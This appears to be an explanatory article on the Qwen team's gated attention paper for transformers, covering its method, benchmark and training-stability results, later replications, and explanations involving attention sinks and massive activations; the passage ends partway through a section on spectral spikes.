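# The Qwen team's gated attention paper and its NeurIPS 2025 best paper award

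## How attention works and what the paper added to it

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Zihan Qiu, Zekun Wang and colleagues, describes a small change to the transformer, the neural network design used in most current language models. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in a text. The change adds a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that scales the result of each attention computation before it reaches the rest of the network. The paper's main claim is that the gate consistently makes models more accurate and their training more stable.

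Nine of the thirteen authors belong to the Qwen team, the group at Alibaba that develops the Qwen language models. The other four are Zeyu Huang of the University of Edinburgh, Kaiyue Wen of Stanford, Songlin Yang of MIT and Suozhi Huang of Tsinghua. Qiu and colleagues posted the preprint on 10 May 2025. They also released code and trained models, which have the same date on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's largest conferences, where they gave a twenty-minute talk on 4 December and won a best paper award. For the proceedings, they changed the abstract only slightly, adding the gate's effect on the "massive activations" explained below and a sentence noting that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the gate.

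"More accurate" here means, first of all, lower perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct next token in a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one sixth would have a perplexity of 6. The average before exponentiation is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss should fall more or less smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. Such a loss spike can pass within a few steps or end in divergence, where the model stops learning and the run fails.

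### One attention layer, step by step

A transformer holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector, so the hidden state is a running sum of the layers' contributions. X denotes the matrix of (normalized) hidden states that enters an attention layer, with one row per token.

The layer first multiplies X by three learned matrices:

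Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V

Each token gets a query, a key and a value. The model matches queries with keys, and the values carry the content that moves from one token to another.

Next comes the matching. For a given token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including itself (a language model of this kind has no access to later tokens) and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The weights are therefore all positive and sum to 1. The layer uses them to average the value vectors:

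Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

Suppose there are three tokens and the scores are 1.79, 0 and 1.10. The exponentials are about 6, 1 and 3, so the weights are about 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the three value vectors are (2, −1), (5, −1) and (1, −1), the weighted average is (2, −1).

A layer runs many such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own projections. The larger model in the Qwen experiments has 15 billion parameters and 32 query heads per layer, with vectors of length 128. Groups of these heads share keys and values to save memory. The layer joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix, the output projection W_O. It then adds the result to the hidden state.

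### Why a head has no direct way to output nothing

Heads specialize, and at many tokens a given head has nothing useful to contribute. The best update would then be zero, but softmax weights always sum to 1, so the head can move weight between tokens but cannot lower the total. In the example above, all three value vectors have −1 as their second entry, so the output's second entry is −1 whatever the weights are. Its first entry must be between 1 and 5.

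Models learn a way around this during training. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found that one head in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, put almost all its weight on separator tokens, full stops and commas. Those tokens had small value vectors, so the average came out close to zero and the hidden state hardly changed. In a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, uninformative background patches had the same role. A token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. Qiu and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2023) with formally identifying the phenomenon. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, the only one that every other token can attend to.

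The workaround requires the sink's score to be far above the rest, because softmax weights approach zero but never reach it. In a text of 4,096 tokens whose other scores are all equal, the sink's score must exceed them by about 12.9 to collect 99% of the weight, and by about 15.2 to collect 99.9%. Giving the other tokens exactly zero weight would take an infinite gap. Bondarenko and colleagues hypothesized that the need for a wide gap distorts the rest of the network. Normalization shrinks large hidden states before the layer computes its scores, so an earlier layer must produce extreme values for a wide gap to survive. Since the softmax never quite reaches zero, the training signal keeps pushing those values up.

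A massive activation is a value in the hidden state that is far larger than the others, typically on a sink token. Bondarenko and colleagues used the broader word "outlier" for any value more than six standard deviations from the mean. In the late BERT layers they inspected, over 97% of the outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas.

### The gate

The gate gives the head a direct way to shrink its output. Its formula is

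Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of the heads after the weighted average and before the output projection. X is the matrix of hidden states from which the layer computes its queries, and W is a new learned matrix. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Y′ is the result, which goes to the output projection.

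In the earlier example, the head output was Y = (2, −1). If XW is −4 for the current token, the sigmoid gives a factor of 0.018, so the gate is nearly closed and Y′ = (0.036, −0.018). If XW is +4, the factor is 0.982 and Y′ = (1.964, −0.982), almost the full output. The softmax weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in both cases. Because the factor depends on the current token, the same head's gate can be nearly closed at one token and open at the next.

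The gate in that example is headwise, meaning that one factor scales the whole head. An elementwise gate has a separate factor for each dimension. With sigmoid inputs of −4 for the first dimension and +4 for the second, the output would be (0.036, −0.982). In the 15-billion-parameter model, a headwise gate uses 32 factors per token in each layer and adds 1.6 million parameters in total, while an elementwise gate uses 4,096 factors and adds 201 million parameters.

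A gate can also be placed on the value vectors, before the averaging. It follows the same formula, but its factor comes from the token that supplies the value, whereas an output gate's factor comes from the token whose output is being computed. With a value gate, an earlier token therefore passes on the same scaled-down value to every later one, while an output gate can suppress the mixture at one position and keep it at another.

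Raschka points out in the explainer *Gated attention* that the output gate doesn't change the attention weights, the keys and values a model stores while generating text, or the way attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length. The claim about the weights holds for a single pass through the layer, but a model trained with a gate from the start may well learn quite different weights, since it no longer needs a sink to keep a head's output small.

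### Earlier gates

None of the paper's components was new in 2025. Qiu and colleagues begin their survey of earlier work with LSTMs (1997), recurrent networks that use gates to control what they keep from one time step to the next, and Highway Networks (2015), which applied gates to very deep feed-forward networks. Gates later became standard in the feed-forward layers of transformers and in several alternatives to softmax attention that need less computation.

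Gated softmax attention goes back at least to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The main article, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), introduces the operation only as "a variant of axial attention" and leaves the full architecture to a supplement. The supplement lists algorithms including "MSA row-wise gated self-attention with pair bias" and a column-wise counterpart (an MSA is an alignment of related protein sequences). *Inside AlphaFold2*, a blog post on the architecture, describes the gate as a sigmoid multiplied element by element with the attention output, the same operation as the Qwen team's elementwise gate. The related-work section of the May 2025 preprint does not mention AlphaFold.

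Qiu and colleagues describe the work of Bondarenko and colleagues as the closest precedent. Bondarenko and colleagues traced the outliers to heads with nothing to add, then put a sigmoid gate on each head's output, computed from that head's slice of the hidden state. Their aim was quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a few bits so that it needs less computation to run. A few huge values can ruin the result. In BERT, the gate cut the largest activation from about 735 to 39. Rounding to 8 bits raised the ungated model's perplexity from 4.49 to roughly 1,300, but raised the gated model's only from 4.45 to 4.65.

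Qiu and colleagues describe this as a result about "encoder models like BERT and ViT", which is too narrow. Bondarenko and colleagues also trained gated versions of OPT, a family of text-generating models of the same broad type as Qwen, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They did not find a consistent gain in accuracy before rounding. Perplexity improved from 15.84 to 15.55 in the smallest OPT model but worsened slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21, in the largest, and they warned that the improvements might not carry over to bigger models.

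*Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) provided firmer evidence on accuracy two months before the Qwen preprint. The paper was mainly about a forget gate, which lowers the attention scores of older tokens before the softmax, but one version of the model also had an output gate. The researchers measured the output gate's effect separately in models with 360 million parameters. Adding the output gate to a simpler version lowered perplexity from 7.08 to 6.88, and removing it from the full design raised perplexity from 6.62 to 6.86. They narrowed other layers to make room for the gate, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. Still, these were small models with short training runs, and all of them also had a forget gate.

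When Alibaba Cloud announced the award, it called the Qwen paper "the first in the industry to systematically examine" how attention gating affects large models. That description is defensible given the breadth and scale of the paper's comparison. Qiu and colleagues did not invent the gate, however, and do not claim to have done so.

### What does the gate do alone?

The Qwen team argues that earlier work usually introduced gates alongside other changes, so nobody could tell which part had helped. Native Sparse Attention (2025), for instance, combines gates with a scheme in which each token attends to only part of the text, and its reported gains are for the two together.

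Qiu and colleagues tested whether the benefit of Switch Heads (2024) depends on selecting among experts. In that design, a head has several alternative projections, called experts, and sigmoid scores select and weight a few of them for each token. They rebuilt it in their 15-billion-parameter model, which had a perplexity of 6.026 without any change. Choosing two of eight value experts lowered perplexity to 5.870. Using only one expert, which leaves nothing to select and reduces the mechanism to a headwise gate on the values, lowered it further, to 5.808. The one-expert version added 3 million parameters, compared with 25 million for the eight-expert version.

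At least in this setting, the benefit credited to routing appeared with the gate alone. So Qiu and colleagues took ordinary softmax attention and varied only the gate: where it sits, whether it acts on whole heads or individual dimensions, whether heads share it, whether it multiplies or adds, and which function computes it.

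## The evidence that the gate improves accuracy and training stability

Qiu and colleagues did most of the comparison on one design, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 15 billion parameters. In an MoE model, the feed-forward network that follows attention in each transformer layer is made up of many small networks called experts. The Qwen model has 128 experts and a router that picks eight for each token, so only 2.54 billion parameters are active at a time. They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens, with the same schedule for the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the parameters). They then tried the best gate in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They trained these models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, on 400 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens.

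The reported perplexity is an average over text not used in training, covering English, Chinese, code, mathematics, law and literature. The Qwen team also tested the models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and C-Eval (Chinese exam questions).

### Where a gate helps

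Besides output gates and value gates, the comparison covered gates in three other positions: on the queries, on the keys, and after the output projection has mixed the heads together.

Besides the elementwise and headwise gates, Qiu and colleagues tried averaging the factors across heads, so that all heads share them. They also tried an additive version, in which the layer adds the gate's value to the head's output instead of multiplying by it. They also replaced the sigmoid with SiLU, x·σ(x), which has no upper limit and so can enlarge an output as well as shrink it.

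| Change to the 15B MoE model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| Output gate, elementwise | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
| Output gate, headwise | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| Output gate, shared across heads | 201 | 5.801 | 60.06 | 53.15 |
| Output gate, additive (SiLU) | 201 | 5.821 | 60.06 | 53.30 |
| Output gate, SiLU for sigmoid | 201 | 5.822 | 60.49 | 54.59 |
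| Value gate, elementwise | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 | 53.97 |
| Value gate, headwise | 0.2 | 5.808 | 59.32 | 53.53 |
| Query gate | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 | 53.97 |
| Key gate | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 | 50.49 |
| Gate after the output projection | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 | 50.87 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 | 52.16 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 | 53.30 |
| 4 more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 | 52.54 |

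The gate's position matters most. The elementwise output gate lowers perplexity by 4.4% and the elementwise value gate by 3.4%, while a gate anywhere else lowers it by less than 1%. Gates on queries and keys can change a head's attention weights, but those weights still sum to 1.

The form of the output gate matters less, since every version ended with a perplexity between 5.76 and 5.83. The evidence is mixed for a point Qiu and colleagues stress, that each head needs its own factors. Sharing the elementwise factors across heads raised perplexity from 5.761 to 5.801, but that is barely worse than the headwise gate's 5.792, and the shared and headwise versions have nearly identical MMLU scores. The headwise gate has a clearer lead on GSM8K and C-Eval.

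The tables contain one figure per variant and no error bars, so small differences are weak evidence. The key gate and the gate after the output projection give a rough idea of the noise, because both ended within about 0.01 of the unmodified model's perplexity. The output gate lowered perplexity by 0.265, which is far more than that. Its two-point gain on MMLU also looks reliable, since the test has about 14,000 questions and the sampling error on each score is about 0.4 points.

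GSM8K is much noisier. With 1,319 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the output gate's gain of 2.35 points is 31 more correct answers. The preprint's GSM8K scores for the elementwise value gate are also inconsistent. Two tables list 53.97 and another lists 51.33, although the gate's perplexity, MMLU and HellaSwag figures agree in all three. This discrepancy is larger than the output gate's gain on the test, and the lower score would put the value gate behind the unmodified model. Perplexity and MMLU are more reliable for ranking the two gates, and the output gate does better on both.

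### Do the extra parameters explain the gain?

The elementwise output gate adds 201 million parameters, only 1.3% of the model's total, but every token uses all of them, so they make up about 8% of the active parameters. Adding that many active parameters ought to improve a model somewhat, whatever they are used for.

Qiu and colleagues anticipated this objection and spent parameters in other ways. Raising the number of query heads from 32 to 48 also costs 201 million, and it lowered perplexity only to 5.953, about 28% of the gate's improvement. Four more experts cost twice as much and reached 5.964. (The extra experts did produce a better C-Eval score than the elementwise gate, 63.19 against 62.20, so the gate did not win on every measure.)

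The headwise gate is even better evidence because it adds almost no parameters. The gate's weight matrix needs one column per factor, and a headwise gate has only one factor per head, for a total of 32 columns. An elementwise gate has a factor for each of a head's 128 dimensions, so its matrix is 128 times as large, with 4,096 columns.

The gates' absolute sizes can be worked out from the table. A gate after the output projection has one factor for each dimension of the hidden state. It adds about half as many parameters as the elementwise output gate, which has 4,096 factors, so the hidden state must have about 2,048 dimensions. The elementwise gate then has 2,048 × 4,096 weights, or 8.4 million, in each layer and 201 million across 24 layers. The headwise gate has 2,048 × 32 weights per layer, or 1.6 million in total. It achieved 88% of the elementwise gate's reduction in perplexity with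 less than a hundredth of the parameters, so added capacity can explain little of the result.

Running time is a separate cost. Qiu and colleagues put the slowdown from gating at less than 2%.

### Smaller gains in dense models

In the dense models, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward networks to offset the parameters the gate adds, so the gated and ungated versions have the same total. The gains are smaller in these models.

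| Dense 1.7B model | Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Perplexity without gate | With elementwise output gate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 400 billion | 0.004 | 7.499 | 7.404 | 1.3% |
| 28 layers | 3.5 trillion | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 | 0.8% |
| 48 layers | 400 billion | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 | 1.8% |
| 48 layers | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 | 3.6% |

The 3.5-trillion-token run is the closest to how developers train small models, and its reduction in perplexity is less than a fifth of the 4.4% in the MoE model. The stricter accounting of parameters is not the main reason for this gap, because the headwise gate added almost no parameters in either setting, yet it lowered perplexity by 3.9% in the MoE model and by only 0.7% in the 48-layer dense model. Qiu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

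A 0.8% reduction in perplexity is still useful. Training the 28-layer model without a gate on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 400 billion lowered its perplexity from 7.499 to 6.180. If the loss falls by the same amount with each doubling of the data, the gate helps about as much as 10% more training data would. It may help more than that, since returns on data usually diminish. The estimate is crude because the two runs also differ in batch size (the number of texts in each training step) and learning rate.

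The table compares four pairs of models on six tests each, and the gated model scored higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is GSM8K for the 48-layer models trained on 400 billion tokens, where the gated model scored 32.37 and the ungated model scored 32.98. Qiu and colleagues mostly used learning rates and batch sizes tuned for the ungated model, which, if anything, favors that model.

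The 3.6% improvement in the last row probably reflects stability as much as accuracy. That run used four times the batch size of the 400-billion-token run and a higher learning rate. Without the gate, the model finished with a perplexity of 7.363, hardly better than the 7.421 it had reached with 40% of the data. Something in the new settings evidently limited its improvement, and the gate made up part of the shortfall.

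### Training at higher learning rates

Higher learning rates and larger batches can speed up training and sometimes improve it, until the run becomes unstable. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the gate changes that limit by training the 48-layer model at a peak learning rate of 0.008, twice the normal value.

With 400 billion tokens, the ungated model's perplexity rose from 7.421 to 9.195, and its GSM8K score fell from 32.98 to 15.24. With 1 trillion tokens and the larger batch, its training diverged. The gated model trained successfully in both cases, reaching perplexities of 7.325 and 7.078.

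This is strong evidence that the gate lets a model tolerate a higher learning rate, but it is less clear whether the higher rate is worth using. In the 400-billion-token setting, the gated model's perplexity was slightly worse at a learning rate of 0.008 than at 0.004 (7.325 against 7.288), although MMLU rose by two points and GSM8K by more than four. In the 1-trillion-token setting, raising the rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 improved perplexity by only 0.3%.

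Sandwich normalization, which rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward block to a standard size before adding it to the hidden state, also stabilized the 400-billion-token run at a learning rate of 0.008. But the resulting perplexity of 7.407 was practically the same as the unmodified model's at half that rate. The gate both stabilized training at 0.008 and improved accuracy, with a perplexity 1.1% lower.

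Both remedies shrink the very large values that build up in the hidden state, so Qiu and colleagues tested whether capping those values would be enough to stabilize training. They clipped the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks to between −300 and 300, and then to between −100 and 100, before adding them to the hidden state. With either limit, training at a learning rate of 0.008 failed to converge properly. They concluded that large values in the hidden state cannot be the sole cause of the instability, and that its causes need more study.

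The Qwen team also reports that the gate nearly eliminated loss spikes in the 3.5-trillion-token run. The evidence is a plot of the two training curves, with no count of the spikes.

According to the abstract, the gate also "improves scaling properties". The experiments show that the gate helps in deeper models and with larger batches and learning rates, but they do not include a series of increasing model sizes, which researchers normally use to establish how an improvement scales.

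### The Qwen3.8-Next stress test

The Qwen team counted loss spikes in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026). They trained an MoE model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. To provoke instability in a model of this moderate size, they held the learning rate at a multiple of its best value instead of lowering it over time. They counted a spike whenever the loss at a step was more than 0.1 above the median of the surrounding 201 steps.

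The baseline model used the structure of the preceding generation, Qwen3.5, and was trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer (the algorithm that turns training errors into parameter changes). Its training had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 steps at twice the best learning rate and 183 at four times the best rate.

Qwen3.5 almost certainly had the output gate, though the team does not say so outright. The new model has the gate. When the team compared the new model's early training with that of the Qwen3.5 structure, it named two architectural changes, a gated residual (a wider hidden state that each block reads through a gate) and an additional embedding layer, but did not list the output gate as a change.

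If so, the gate does not prevent loss spikes under all conditions. This is consistent with the 2025 results, because those experiments went no higher than twice the normal learning rate. At that rate, the Qwen3.5 architecture still spiked only occasionally. The stress test also did not include a version without the output gate, so it does not show how much worse training would have been without it. Only one in four layers of the Qwen3.5 architecture uses softmax attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size memory of the text and has its own output gate.

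The choice of optimizer also strongly affected training stability. With AdamW, the Qwen3.5 architecture crossed the threshold at which the training software cuts back oversized updates on 213 of 19,932 steps. With Muon, which updates each weight matrix with roughly equal strength in every direction, the same architecture never reached that threshold, even at four times the best learning rate. Adding the gated residual to Muon removed the remaining loss spikes.

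One part of the test isolated the effect of GatedNorm, which is separate from the output gate and multiplies the normalized hidden state by learned factors. At three times the best learning rate, with AdamW and everything else unchanged, turning on GatedNorm reduced spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. This supports the broader idea that multiplicative gates stabilize training, and suggests that the output gate had left considerable room for improvement.

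### Tests by other groups

Developers outside Alibaba have adopted the gate. For example, Raschka describes an elementwise version in Trinity Large. But adoption does not show how much the gate contributes, and controlled comparisons are scarcer.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*. They put a sigmoid output gate in a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on 36 billion tokens. With the usual random starting weights, the gate lowered the loss by only about 0.004, which reduces perplexity by about 0.4%. That is half the Qwen team's gain in its 3.5-trillion-token run and a third of its gain in the shorter 28-layer run.

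The gate lowered the loss much more when the starting weights were small. The standard method draws them from a distribution whose spread is 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the weight matrix. Hang and colleagues also tried 1/d, which for 2,048 inputs is about 0.0005 instead of 0.022. With this smaller spread, the gate lowered the loss by about 0.047, or 4.6% in perplexity. Small starting weights had increased the model's attention to the first token, which may have given the gate more to correct. Hang and colleagues conclude that the gate, together with a change to a constant in the normalization, improves training only when the starting weights are small.

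That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gate helping in every setting, but the experiment differs from the Qwen team's in ways that could matter. It used less than a tenth of the data in the shortest Qwen run and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, a twentieth of the Qwen value. If part of the gate's benefit comes from making aggressive training settings workable, a run with milder settings would show less of it. The Qwen team's dense results are consistent with this, since the largest gain came with the largest batch and the highest learning rate in the table. The MoE result fits less well, because the gain was larger than in any dense run even though the learning rate was only 0.002.

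Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, indicates how reliable such small differences are. Wang trained models with 10 million to 350 million parameters, using three random seeds for each variant. Wang did not test the output gate but did test a value gate, which scales each value vector by a single factor computed from that vector. It lowered the loss by 0.0113 in the smallest model and by 0.0091 at 124 million parameters, where the standard error was 0.0011. The value gate therefore has a real benefit in small models, lowering perplexity by roughly 1%. Other differences were much less certain. At 350 million parameters, a learned term that lets the attention weights sum to less than 1 improved the loss by 0.0103, with a standard error of 0.0084. With that much noise, a difference of 0.004 from unrepeated runs, like the one Hang and colleagues found, could easily be chance.

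The largest outside comparison is in *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun, 2026), a technical report from a Chinese AI company. StepFun trained two versions of an MoE model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, in which most attention layers could look back only 512 tokens. One version had a headwise output gate, and the other had learned sink tokens, which are extra entries that can absorb attention when nothing in the text is relevant. The gated version scored higher on all six tests, averaging 64.4 against 62.5. The gate can therefore outperform an alternative solution at a much larger scale than the Qwen team tested, but StepFun did not report a version with neither feature, so the gate's total benefit remains unknown.

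StepFun then used the gate in its released 196-billion-parameter model, which trained on 17.2 trillion tokens with a single brief loss spike. The company also used an improved version of Muon and monitored the run closely for several kinds of failure, so the run does not show whether the gate itself improved stability.

*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) combines gates with a method that lets each token attend to only part of the text, and it reports far fewer loss spikes and a doubled learning rate. However, five of its measurements of ungated and gated models match those of Qiu and colleagues digit for digit, including a largest activation of 1,053 without the gate and 94 with it. Separately trained models would almost never agree so exactly, so these figures should not count as an independent replication.

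## Why the gate works and whether attention sinks are a fault

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why the output gate helps. In the 2025 paper, Qiu and colleagues say it makes attention more expressive and filters out irrelevant context. In January 2026, many of the same researchers proposed that attention sinks serve a useful function, which the gate performs more directly. In November 2026, a group at KAIST, a South Korean university, argued that the gate selectively weakens a pattern that sinks create in the attention output. These explanations overlap, but they differ on whether a sink is a fault or just another way to do what the gate does.

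### A non-linearity between two linear maps

An attention head multiplies its input vectors by its value matrix W_V, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies that average by its part of the output projection W_O. For fixed attention weights, the averaging is linear, so the two multiplications are equivalent to a single multiplication by the matrix W_V W_O. In the 15-billion-parameter model, this matrix maps vectors of length 2,048 to vectors of the same length through an intermediate vector of length 128, so its rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can span, is at most 128. Each group of eight heads also shares one W_V, which constrains them further.

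Qiu and colleagues argue that a gate between the two matrices makes the combined map more expressive, because the gate's factors vary, which keeps the matrices from merging into one. This would also explain why a gate after W_O has almost no effect. They tested the idea by making other changes between the matrices. The last column below shows each drop in perplexity as a fraction of the elementwise gate's drop of 0.265.

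| Change to the heads' output | Non-linear? | Perplexity | Share of the gate's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.026 | – |
| Elementwise output gate | Yes | 5.761 | 100% |
| Add SiLU of a learned projection | Yes | 5.821 | 77% |
| Normalize each head's output | Yes | 5.847 | 68% |
| Add a learned projection without SiLU | No | 5.882 | 54% |
| Multiply by learned constants | No | 5.917 | 41% |
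| Apply SiLU to the output | Yes | 5.975 | 19% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the gains likely come from non-linearity, but their figures also support the view that much of the improvement doesn't depend on it. Adding a learned projection of the current token's hidden state, a purely linear change, achieved 54% of the improvement. Extra parameters may explain part of that 54%, since using 201 million parameters for more query heads achieved 28%.

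The improvement from learned constants is harder to explain. In this version, which Qiu and colleagues call an input-independent gate, each dimension has one factor that is the same for every token. Multiplying by constants and then by W_O is equivalent to multiplying by a different W_O, so this model can compute only what the ungated model can. A constant factor is linear, so it doesn't add the non-linearity that Qiu and colleagues suggest as the explanation. The improvement more likely comes from how the model trains. For example, the constants start at one half, which shrinks every head's output from the first step.

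SiLU alone is non-linear and achieves only 19%. This is weaker evidence against the Qwen team's account than it looks, because SiLU is almost a straight line near zero. Head outputs in an ungated model average about 0.05 in size, and SiLU turns 0.05 into 0.0256, while halving it would give 0.025.

The best evidence that non-linearity helps is the normalized version, which divides each head's output by the root mean square of its entries. It adds almost no parameters and achieves 68% of the improvement. This result also weakens the idea that heads mainly need a way to output nothing, because a normalized output has about the same size at every token. Non-linearity probably contributes, but it does not account for the whole gain.

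### Sparse filtering

The second part of the 2025 explanation is that the gate is sparse, with most of its factors close to zero. The factors depend on the current token, so a head can discard gathered information that is irrelevant to that token. For several gates, Qiu and colleagues measured the average factor, the attention on the first token, and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

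| Version of the 15B MoE model | Mean factor | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Share of the gate's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | – |
| Elementwise output gate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 100% |
| Headwise output gate | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 88% |
| Output gate shared across heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 85% |
| Elementwise value gate | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 78% |
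| Output gate limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 48% |
| Learned constants | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 41% |

The sink was strongest in layer 21 of the ungated model, where the first token received 83% of the attention. With the gate, that token received 4%.

The limited gate is the most informative version. Its formula is 0.5 + 0.5σ(x), so it's non-linear and depends on the current token, but it can't fall below one half. It left the sink almost intact and gave only about half of the improvement. The gate's ability to close therefore seems to matter, as the sparsity explanation predicts.

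The value gate reduced massive activations nearly as much as the output gate did but left far more attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues infer that attention sinks can form without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in models with 7 billion parameters. Sandwich normalization cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the paper's measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

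An appendix to the 2025 paper points to a different explanation. The gate reduced the average size of the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the average in the ungated model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate "might serve a similar function as attention sink".

### Sinks as a way to rescale

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, where they argue that a sink's main function is to shrink the contribution of the other tokens. Nine of the 2025 paper's thirteen authors also worked on the new study.

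Suppose the other tokens' values average 2.0 and the sink's value is 0. If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.1. Without a sink, the output is 2.0, and a gate of 0.05 also reduces it to 0.1. In general, a sink with a value of zero and a weight of s multiplies the average of the other tokens' values by 1 − s, as a headwise gate could, but only the sink requires an extreme attention score to do this.

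The same thing can happen when a layer normalizes the hidden state. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged. If the first entry rises to 10, the root mean square is about 5.1 and the other three entries shrink to 0.2. A residual sink, the study's term for a fixed dimension that stays large across most tokens, can therefore control the size of all the others. In one of the study's models, the layers then multiplied the normalized residual sink by a learned weight as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most dimensions, so the sink's own content hardly mattered.

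To test whether models need these outliers, Qiu and colleagues trained dense models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. The ungated model reached a loss of 1.964. When they capped the hidden state at 1,000, the loss spiked often and ended at 1.970. With a cap of 100 or lower, training diverged.

With the output gate, capping did little harm. The gated model reached 1.957 without a cap, 1.958 with a cap of 1,000 and 1.960 with a cap of 10. This comparison is the best evidence for their account. A failed run alone would be weaker evidence, because capping a value also blocks the training signal to it. The comparison also suggests that the clipping runs in the 2025 paper failed because the cap removed the model's means of rescaling without providing another.

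They also replaced the normalization layers with Dynamic Tanh, a function that squashes each dimension separately, so no dimension can rescale another. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but training diverged at the normal learning rate of 0.0043. The best run without the output gate used a rate of 0.0005 and had a loss of 2.216, 0.252 worse than the unmodified model. (The study's table lists 0.259, the difference from the gated model.) With the gate, Dynamic Tanh worked at a learning rate of 0.002 and reached a loss of 2.041.

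Sun and colleagues got a very different result with Dynamic Tanh. Their 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 10.0 with it and 10.1 without it, even though its largest activation was only 153. Their learning rate was 0.0003, less than a tenth of the Qwen team's. Outliers may therefore be essential only when the training settings are aggressive. The title of the 2026 study makes a broader claim, that this kind of rescaling "is Essential for Transformer Training".

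The gate lowered the loss by only 0.007 in the 2026 study, a 0.7% drop in perplexity. This account predicts a small gain, since a model with sinks can already do most of what a gate does. The drop is also close to the 0.8% in the longest dense run of the 2025 paper. The account does not explain why the gate lowered perplexity by 4.4% in the MoE model.

The gate does not remove every outlier. In Qwen3-Next, which has the gate, Qiu and colleagues found weaker attention sinks and no massive activations, with a maximum of 38.5 in the hidden state. However, dimension 1572 was consistently larger than all the others across tokens. They argue that this residual sink remains because the output gate replaces the rescaling in attention but not in the normalization layers.

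Their remedy is GatedNorm, which follows each normalization with a second gate:

y′ = y ⊙ σ(W_up swish(W_down y))

Here y is the normalized hidden state, and swish is another name for SiLU. W_down compresses y to a short vector, for example one of length 16, and W_up expands it again. In the gated 2-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. In an MoE model with about 24 billion parameters, it raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79. Nearly two-fifths of that gain came from MATH, where the score rose from 53.92 to 62.70.

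GatedNorm also helped with quantization. With a standard method for smoothing outliers, rounding weights and activations to 4 bits lowered the model's score by 1.23 points with GatedNorm and 1.48 without it.

These results are good evidence that models use outliers to rescale. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why models need to do so.

### The pattern that sinks leave in the output

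*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) asks whether the gate suppresses sinks in particular or shrinks everything. Suppose three tokens give the first token 90%, 50% and 70% of their attention. Their outputs then contain 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 times the first token's value vector. These multiples of one vector form a rank-one pattern, and a strong sink can make such a pattern stand out in the output of a whole layer.

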